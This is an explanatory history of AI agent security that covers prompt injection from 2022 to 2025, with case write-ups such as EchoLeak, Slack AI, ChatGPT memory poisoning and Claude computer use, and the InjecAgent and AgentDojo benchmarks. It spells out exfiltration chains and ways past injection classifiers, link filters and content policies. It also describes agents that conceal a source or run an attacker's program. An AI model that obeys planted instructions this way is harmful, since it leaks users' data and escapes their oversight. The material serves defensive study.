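# The history of AI agent security since 2024

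## What is an AI agent, and how can a stranger's text take control of it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions over several steps. To sort an inbox, book a trip or fix a bug, an agent reads messages, web pages and files that other people wrote. Some of that text may contain instructions, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is the central problem of AI agent security.

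### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A plain chatbot takes in what its user types and produces text. If somebody tricks it into producing something foolish, the harm is mostly limited to the text itself. Developers turn a chatbot into an agent by adding tools, retrieval, memory and permission to act. Tools are functions, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox or running a command. The model calls them by writing a request in a set format, which ordinary software then carries out. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and copies their text into the model's input. Memory saves notes from one session for use in another. Permission to act is the set of things the software will do at the model's request without first asking a person.

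There is no agreed point at which a chatbot becomes an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counts only those that can do most of a task alone while relying on a person for critical decisions. In practice, this requires write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a good deal of both. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes it clicking and typing inside the user's own browser. The survey's definition is probably too narrow for security purposes, because an assistant that can only read mail, search files and display an answer can still leak a secret without changing anything on the user's computer.

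### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. When an email assistant runs, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one such sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to this combining of trusted instructions and outside data into a "unified input".

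Older software had a similar flaw, which engineers learned to fix. Many websites once built database commands by pasting a visitor's words into commands written in SQL, the usual database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database engine never treats the words as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for the same fix for language models. But one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instructions and input, and injected text in the input field still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the approach looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the model architectures of the time.

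The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken much the same position. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Rather than compare it to SQL injection, he prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a highly privileged component that an outsider with few privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

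Developers use special markers to label parts of the sequence, such as the user's turn and the output of a tool, and companies train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label a passage carried. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation whose labels they had removed or replaced. It still classified passages in the style of a model's own reasoning as reasoning, with a probability of about 85%, even when the labels marked them as user text. An attacker can therefore use that style to make injected text register as the model's own reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data,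 the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The detailed case study uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the pattern held in the others they probed.

Not every hidden instruction works. In Ye and colleagues' agent tests, ordinary fake commands on a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. But a model's output varies from run to run, and an attacker can usually try again. When CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each against an agent built on a late-2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts. They found at least one working attack on each of the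 13 leading models tested, although attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

### Injection, jailbreaking, and who writes the text

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into a model, for instance to get an answer the model would normally refuse. An attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that has combined trusted and untrusted text.

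The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters because they have different victims. A jailbreaker is normally the user and wants something from the model, while someone who injects a prompt into an agent may be after the user's files. The terms are still used loosely. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security risks, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar also warns that a product promising "prompt injection protection" may cover only one of these problems, which seems fair even though Pillar sells security products itself.

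In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that the agent will read while working, and needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter uses the software as usual and sees nothing wrong. Indirect injection is much more serious with agents because they read a lot of outside material while holding the user's permissions.

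### How an image can carry a file out

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant. It can read the inbox, search the user's documents and display formatted answers with pictures. A user asks it to summarise the new mail.

1. A stranger has sent a message that looks routine but also contains instructions for any assistant that processes it. The assistant reads the message along with the rest. It is using its permission to read incoming mail, and anybody in the world can send mail.
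2. The model treats the stranger's instructions as part of the task and searches the user's documents for a contract. This uses the permission to read private files, which the user granted for good reasons.
3. The model writes the summary and includes a reference to a picture. The picture's address points to a server that the stranger owns, and the model has attached words from the contract to the end of the address. The permission here is to put images of the model's choosing into an answer.
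4. The user's screen displays the answer. To show the picture, the application requests it from the stranger's server, and the request contains the full address, contract text included. The application has permission to contact outside servers without asking.

The stranger then reads the text in the server's log. The picture can be too small to see, or it may not exist at all. This is a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click anything. An ordinary link can also carry data out, but someone normally has to click it unless the application fetches a preview automatically. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that websites commonly record the addresses people request, so the attacker needs no special equipment to collect the data.

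Each of the four permissions is ordinary, but together they allow the file to be leaked. Willison later named the dangerous combination the lethal trifecta. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes it in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the email is the source and the image request is the sink. It is generally easier to block the sink than to make the model immune to the source.

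Loading pictures only from approved sites helps close this leak, but many trustworthy sites have redirects that forward requests elsewhere, so an approved address can still lead to the attacker. OpenAI adopted a narrower rule for ChatGPT. The agent may automatically fetch an exact address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it in public. An address containing a user's contract would almost certainly fail that test, and the software would then warn the user or tell the agent to try another site. The rule covers only quiet leaks through addresses, so the stranger's message could still make the assistant write a false summary.

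This kind of leak turned up in many products. In December 2023, security researcher Kai Greshake and the firm PromptArmor found it in Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses. According to Willison, the researchers hid white text on a white web page, and asking Writer.com to summarize that page would have leaked part of the user's uploaded private documents. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) listed 14 such reports he had written about between April 2023 and February 2025, including ones on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.

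The messages have also become less crude. OpenAI reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring and tells the assistant that it is authorized to submit an employee's details. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's email. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little to flag in such a note.

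### The work of 2022 and 2023

The earliest known report of the flaw was private. The AI safety startup Preamble wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble's researchers published a paper on the weakness in early September, and the company made the private report public on 22 September.

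By then others had found the problem independently. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. He has always said he did not discover the flaw. A Twitter user had already used the same phrase in May.

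Within days, people were manipulating a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had released to answer posts about remote work using GPT-3. They got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president. The bot could only post, so the harm was limited to embarrassment. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

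In these early cases the attacker addressed the model more or less directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that an application later retrieves. They argued that processing retrieved outside text resembles running a stranger's program. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with a mailbox, an address book, web access and a small memory, and attacked it with planted text. One email made the assistant forward the malicious message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another test the assistant fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. In a third it saved part of the attack to memory, and after a reset the attacker regained control of it as soon as the user asked it to recall the last conversation.

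They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that read the page the user had open. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when the page contained it. The filter's designers had apparently considered only the user as a possible attacker. The attacks worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

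Greshake and colleagues tested their attacks only on mock systems or local pages, to avoid harming anybody, and did not measure success rates. The paper therefore shows that the attacks were possible in early 2023 but gives little evidence of how often they would have worked. For many attacks, the first draft often worked, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that the attacks took little skill.

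### How researchers report and rate a flaw

Three terms from ordinary software security recur in the reports that followed. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one vulnerability. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Coordinated disclosure means the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it.

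Prompt injection fits this system awkwardly. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everybody already knew that prompts could steer models. It is also unclear what would count as a fix. A vendor can close one route by stopping its application from loading a stranger's picture, but Preamble had reported a weakness in the model itself. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, that weakness had no quick fix, and GPT-3 was still open to the same attack four months after the private report, when other people found it and posted it on Twitter.

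## What did researchers warn of in 2024, and how did vendors respond?

During 2024, companies connected language models to office email, workplace chat and desktop computers, and security researchers attacked these systems. By the end of the year, researchers had shown on commercial products that an email could take over an office assistant and that a post in a public chat channel could extract a secret from a private one. They had also shown that a web page could leave lasting instructions in a chatbot's memory or get an agent to run a stranger's program. Prompts that copy themselves from one assistant to another also worked, but only in a laboratory. Vendors' responses varied a lot. Slack, for example, rejected a report, then shipped a patch within a day.

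### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their email, Teams messages, calendar and company files. In August 2024 Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security firm Zenity, gave two talks on Microsoft's assistants at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. He described the main attack in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). An outsider sends the employee an email, Teams message or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, which the employee does not have to open. If the employee later asks Copilot for something that makes it retrieve the message, such as a summary of their mail, the instructions enter the model's input. The attacker then controls what Copilot searches for, what it answers and which sources it cites.

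The attacker has to guess roughly what the employee will ask. Bargury thought this was easy, because Microsoft shows users a list of suggested requests, and the first was to summarise email. His team counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which stopped the attack. He also thought that blocking the wording he had used would help little, because finding another that worked would take a few minutes on average.

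In one demonstration, an employee asks Copilot for bank details, and Copilot gives the attacker's account while still citing the genuine file. In another, which Bargury previewed in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), Copilot directs the user to a fake Microsoft login page.

The demonstration of data theft was limited because Copilot could read Bing's search results but could not open the pages. The hidden text had Copilot check a yes-or-no fact in the company's files and then show the user one of two links, depending on the answer. The attacker would learn the answer from which page the user opened, so the theft relied on a click, as Willison pointed out in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. The takeover needed no click, but the harm in these demonstrations depended on the employee paying, logging in or following a link.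 In January 2025, the security firm Aim found EchoLeak, a Copilot attack that required no action by the employee, and Microsoft took five months to fix it, according to Fortune (2025).

Bargury also released LOLCopilot, a tool that uses Copilot to write emails in a victim's style and send them to everybody the victim has corresponded with. It works only after an attacker has broken into the victim's account. Press coverage tended not to distinguish attacks that need a compromised account from those that don't, though Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, noted that several of the demonstrations needed one. She added that the demonstrations were proofs of concept and were not evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot in these ways.

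Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, said that the risks of "post-compromise abuse of AI" resemble those of other post-compromise techniques, and that ordinary monitoring helps against them (Thurrott, *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference*, 2024). This is a reasonable answer to LOLCopilot but doesn't address the email attack, which requires no break-in. Misner also said that Microsoft was working with Bargury on the flaws, and Bargury called the cooperation very positive. Bargury's main complaint was that customers could not properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product. His company, Zenity, sells security for such assistants, so it had a commercial interest in that complaint.

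### Bots that anyone could question

Bargury's other talk concerned Copilot Studio, which lets employees who are not programmers build their own assistants. Most of the problems were in its settings. Copilot Studio's original defaults published new bots to the web without a login. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024) reports that, for many months, another default built the maker's credentials into the bot. A stranger who found such a bot could question it with its maker's permissions, without using prompt injection. According to the slides for Bargury's *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), a feature that asked users to confirm destructive actions was off by default.

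In *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024), Zenity Labs reported finding more than 1,000 exposed bots that belonged to Fortune 500 companies. Zenity said it had extracted sensitive material from them, including legal documents. Bargury told Dark Reading for *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) that there were "tens of thousands" of open bots, which presumably includes every open bot the scan found, whoever owned it. Both counts are Zenity's own.

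Microsoft changed the default after Zenity reported the problem, and gave administrators a way to forbid public bots. The new default did not protect bots that people had already built, as PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* pointed out, and people could still switch the login off. In *Protect Your Copilots*, on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger described a case in which selecting Microsoft's login produced an error, and the next option that worked was no login at all. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed agents "exposed without authentication" among the mistakes it still saw repeatedly in customers' systems.

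### Slack AI, 14 to 21 August

Slack AI answers questions using the messages a user is allowed to read, including those in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the workspace, even ones the user has never joined. PromptArmor, which had worked with Greshake on the Writer.com leak, found a way to use messages in public channels to extract data from private ones and described it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

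In its example, a developer keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both messages and passes them to the model together. The model follows the attacker's instruction and displays a false error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker's server. The attacker never sees the private channel and doesn't need to know what is in it.

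Slack AI should have cited every message that contributed to the answer, which would have warned the developer, but it cited only the developer's own channel. The attacker's post did not appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, Slack AI displayed a phishing link in response to a routine request for a colleague's messages, but this time the citation did lead to the attacker's channel.

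PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. On the same day, Slack AI began using uploaded files and documents from connected drives. Slack asked for more information on 15 August, and PromptArmor sent further videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. They exchanged another question and answer on 16 August. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It wrote that the information in the first video came from a public channel, and that any member being able to search public channels "is intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack deployed a patch that day and announced it on 21 August.

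Slack was right that its public channels are public, but the attacker used an instruction in a public channel to extract a secret from a private one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor was more forgiving, praising the speed of Slack's security team and attributing the misunderstanding to the newness of prompt injection.

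Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The description is fair for the attack PromptArmor tested, which needed both an insider and a click, but there were already reasons to think neither condition would last. PromptArmor expected the new file feature to let outsiders carry out the attack, because an employee might download a PDF containing hidden instructions and then upload it to Slack. It thought this was highly likely to work but hadn't tested it, because the feature arrived after its tests were finished. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about the possibility and received no reply.

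Willison (2024) warned in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that the click could also become unnecessary if a chatbot posted such a link in a chat program that fetches previews automatically. Rehberger noted that developers can turn off previews for messages their apps post to Slack.

### Instructions that stayed in ChatGPT's memory

Rehberger had told OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image's URL. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether a URL was safe to display, but only in the web version. The check ran in the user's app, not on OpenAI's servers, so each new app had to include it. The iPhone app lacked it, as did the macOS and Android apps when they came out in 2024.

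In February 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT, which it released widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Rehberger combined this feature with the unrepaired leak in an attack he called SpAIware. When a user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contains hidden instructions, the model follows them and saves a note to memory. ChatGPT loads its saved notes into every new conversation, and this note contains an instruction to attach the conversation to the address of an invisible picture. The attacker then receives whatever the user types and ChatGPT's replies, in the current conversation and later ones. Greshake and colleagues had planted instructions in the memory of a mock assistant in 2023, and Rehberger did the same to a released product.

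According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that websites could write false memories to ChatGPT, an attack researchers now call memory poisoning. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal data. OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app in September, seventeen months after his first report about images. The fix blocked the image used to leak the data, but websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

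OpenAI's first decision had some logic, since a false memory on its own produces only wrong answers. But the June demonstration showed that a planted instruction can stay in memory until there is a way to send data out, and the two faults together are much worse than either alone.

Vendors handled conventional flaws more readily. The security company Tenable reported one in Copilot Studio on 21 June 2024, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in five days. Microsoft was releasing fixes within a month and had supplied CVE information by the end of July, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024). Vendors set policies on CVE numbers for prompt injection later.

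### A web page that got Claude to run a program

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse, typing and running commands. Within days Rehberger used it to take over the machine Claude was operating, as he described in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*.

Rehberger set up a control server of the kind attackers use to direct infected computers, and put a program that connects to it on a web page. He first tried to get Claude to fetch the program with a typed command, but Claude refused because the address was untrusted. He then wrote a page that asked the reader to download a support tool and start it, much as a fraudster would ask a person. Claude clicked the link, searched for the downloaded file when it could not find it, changed the file's permissions so that it could run,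 and ran it. The computer connected to Rehberger's server, which let him control it.

Claude was cautious about one way of downloading a file but not about a more ordinary one. The separation between browsing and running programs also failed as a safeguard. An attacker usually has to talk a person who visits a bad website through several steps before anything runs. Claude carried out all of them from one short request, working out the steps the request left out.

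Rehberger acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about the danger and that its documentation already warned of prompt injection. The warning left users responsible for keeping the agent away from anything valuable. Jason Martin of the security vendor HiddenLayer published a separate demonstration, *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (2024), on 24 October. Rehberger later used the same text against another agent, OpenHands, and Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that it worked there too.

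### A worm that stayed in the laboratory

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) asked whether a prompt could do the same. They named their worm Morris II, after the worm that disrupted much of the internet in 1988.

The worm is a piece of text with three parts: one makes the model obey it, one makes the model repeat the text in its output, and one does the harm. Suppose an email assistant stores incoming messages and consults them when it drafts a reply. It retrieves the infected message, and the model writes a reply that contains the same text, perhaps along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process repeats. Cohen and colleagues tested spamming and data theft, using instructions in both text and images, on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

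They ran these tests on an email system they had built, as Dark Reading reported in *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. In one configuration, about one generated message in five infected a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews that version and notes that the worm spreads without a click only if the assistant automatically stores the hostile message, retrieves it and uses the output in another message. The worm would spread much more slowly if users read every draft before the assistant sent it.

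Morris II is therefore good evidence that such a worm can work, but not of how far one would spread. Greshake and colleagues had already made a mock assistant forward a malicious email, and Cohen and colleagues added a systematic test of the copying. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a later demonstration, AgentHopper, in which the instructions spread between coding assistants through shared software projects. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment with a different design, in which the worm carries a language model that devises a new attack for each machine it encounters. The experiment ran inside a contained virtual network.

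### The first test suites

A demonstration shows that an attack can succeed, but not how often. Two groups built test suites in 2024 to measure that.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, wrote 17 ordinary user requests, each of which requires outside content such as a product review or a shared note. They combined each request with 62 hostile instructions, 30 to harm the user directly (by moving money or unlocking a door, for instance) and 32 to steal data. This gave 1,054 cases. They ran each case plainly and then again with a stock phrase in front telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. Among the 30 agents they tested were these:

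| Agent | Attack success, plain | Attack success, with stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, prompted | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude-2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned for tools | 6.6% | 7.1% |

A "prompted" model learned to use tools from written instructions alone. Those instructions also told it not to take harmful actions, but evidently that was not enough. Fine-tuning (further training) for tool use seems to have helped more. The stock phrase made Claude-2 safer, perhaps because such a blunt command made the attack easier to recognize. Once the prompted GPT-4 had collected the private data, it forwarded the data about 98% of the time. The percentages leave out responses that Zhan and colleagues could not interpret, so they do not quite measure how often an attacker would succeed in practice.

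InjecAgent was also rather artificial. It assumed that the agent had already chosen the right tool, and gave it a single hostile result. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised this and built simulated workplaces in which an agent had to complete the whole job. Their agents handled email and calendars, a Slack workspace, travel bookings and a bank account. The researchers used ordinary code to check outcomes, such as whether money had left the account, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases.

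Even without attacks, the models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues say in their introduction that attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, but in their detailed tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most effective wording succeeded 47.7% of the time. Results differed widely by setting. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. One travel attack never worked because it required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal information, and the agent often did only one.

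More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that this was because weak models often fail at the attacker's task, just as they fail at the user's. A low attack success rate could therefore reflect an agent's incompetence rather than its security.

The best simple defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside content. An agent asked to summarise email would select only the tool for reading mail, so an injected instruction to send something would fail. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence could not help when the user's task needed the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of cases, or when the agent could not know in advance which tools it would need. Debenedetti and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, that an injection might tell the agent to wait for a later task that gave it the tool the attack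 needed. A detector that scanned incoming text for injections raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The scores from both suites are out of date, because they describe models that companies have since replaced and attacks that use a few fixed phrases. AgentDojo itself is still in use, partly because its makers designed it for others to extend. It now offers more than 900 combinations of tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses it to test attacks that software generates. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers to find out whether comparisons between models hold up when test conditions change. CAISI used repeated attempts and a public contest to measure what attackers achieve when they are free to try again.

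## How did EchoLeak work, and was it a turning point?

EchoLeak was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take data from a company by sending one of its employees an email. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found it in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Aim called it the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI agent, and much of the press repeated the claim. Most of the techniques were already known from attacks on other products, but Aim combined them into an attack that worked in a major office product without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the vulnerability as critical.

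### The attack, safeguard by safeguard

Only a company's own staff can use its Copilot, so an outside attacker has to reach it through an employee's mailbox. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot was built, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of what they found.

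The attacker's email first has to reach the model. Copilot retrieves text that seems relevant to the employee's question, so it would rarely retrieve a short email on one subject. Aim wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to different office topics, such as leave or onboarding, and put the same hidden instructions in every section. In Aim's tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

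**The injection classifier.** Microsoft runs incoming text through a classifier, a model trained to catch prompt injections before they reach Copilot. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would presumably help, but ordinary office emails often ask people to find something and pass it on, so a classifier strict enough to block every injection worded that way would also block many legitimate emails.

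The instructions told Copilot to put sensitive information into the address of a link to the attacker's server. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, which it formats in a simple markup called Markdown. Its filter caught the common way of writing a Markdown link but missed a less common one, in which the address is separate from the link's text. At this stage, Aim could steal the information only if the employee clicked the link.

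**The block on outside images.** Aim replaced the link with an image because browsers load images automatically. Copilot's filter was supposed to remove outside images too, but it had the same gap.

The browser still would not load the picture, because the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load things. The list did include SharePoint and Teams, two of Microsoft's own services, so Aim looked for a function in either that would fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. The one in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the one in Teams had no such condition. The browser requested the picture through Teams, which forwarded the request, including the stolen text, to the attacker's server.

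Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. The email therefore asked its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. According to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Three of these four failures were fairly conventional web bugs, which engineers can fix by making a filter handle every form of link or by taking a domain off a list. The fourth, the classifier's failure, has no comparable fix because a classifier can only estimate whether text is an attack.

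### What Aim meant by "LLM scope violation"

Ravia defines a large language model (LLM) scope violation as a case where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The context is everything in the model's input at that moment. In EchoLeak, a stranger's email got the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context, most of which came from inside the company. Ravia's comparison is essentially the "confused deputy" that David C preferred later that year.

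Ravia argues that the problem needs its own name because a precise name can lead to a precise defence. His example is the stack overflow, a kind of buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a part of memory than it can hold. Once engineers had singled out stack overflows, they could build "stack canaries", which make most such attacks fail. Similarly, a defence against scope violations could look for outside text that would cause an AI system to access internal data, even if the text itself looks harmless. Aim had developed a product for this and recommended it in the same post.

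Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, his comment on Ravia's post, that the pattern Ravia had named was not new and didn't need a special term, since it came from the old failure to separate instructions from data. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's term could still be useful to people building the software around a model, because that software can record which text came from outside.

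The definition also indicates what an attacker could have obtained. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved from the company's files and messages, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The data exposed would therefore have depended a good deal on what the employee had been asking about, with more at risk for someone preparing a merger than for someone checking the holiday rules.

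### Why it counts as zero-click

In Ravia's account, Copilot reads the attacker's email only when the employee asks something that makes Copilot retrieve it. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes the same sequence, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman, however, wrote that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, and The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* repeated this. If the attack had started that way, the email alone would have been enough.

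So Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, overstated the threat when he told Cybersecurity Dive that the attack worked without "any user interaction whatsoever". An employee who never used Copilot was safe. Gruss also compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones, but it was not quite as bad as the ones that work on a phone nobody is touching.

The label is still reasonable because the employee did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve anything, and the question that triggered the attack could be one they would have asked anyway. Training staff to avoid suspicious messages would have made no difference.

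### From report to publication

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft completed the fix in May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its findings until 11 June, when Microsoft also published its advisory.

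Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and BleepingComputer reported that the company had found no evidence of real attacks. Aim knew of no victims either. In the official CVE record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". These statements are probably not independent, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft is best placed to look for signs of an attack. But nobody has produced evidence that one occurred.

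Some headlines could give readers the impression that attackers had used EchoLeak to steal data. One was SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, although the article itself said only that attackers could have used the flaw. Another was TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Even Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, although they also report that nobody had used it in the wild. The only known thefts were Aim's own demonstrations, so it is a mistake to count EchoLeak as a data breach.

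### Was it the first of its kind?

Aim described EchoLeak as a first in several ways. Ravia concludes with the broadest claim, that it was the first practical attack that adversaries could weaponise against an application built on a language model. The narrowest claim is that it was the first zero-click flaw in a widely used AI product to have an AI vulnerability at its core, require no specific user behaviour and place no restriction on which data an attacker could take. Ravia says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or document, or could take only very limited data.

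The broad claim that EchoLeak was a turning point is hard to defend. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", and Johann Rehberger had already published close precedents for nearly every part of it.

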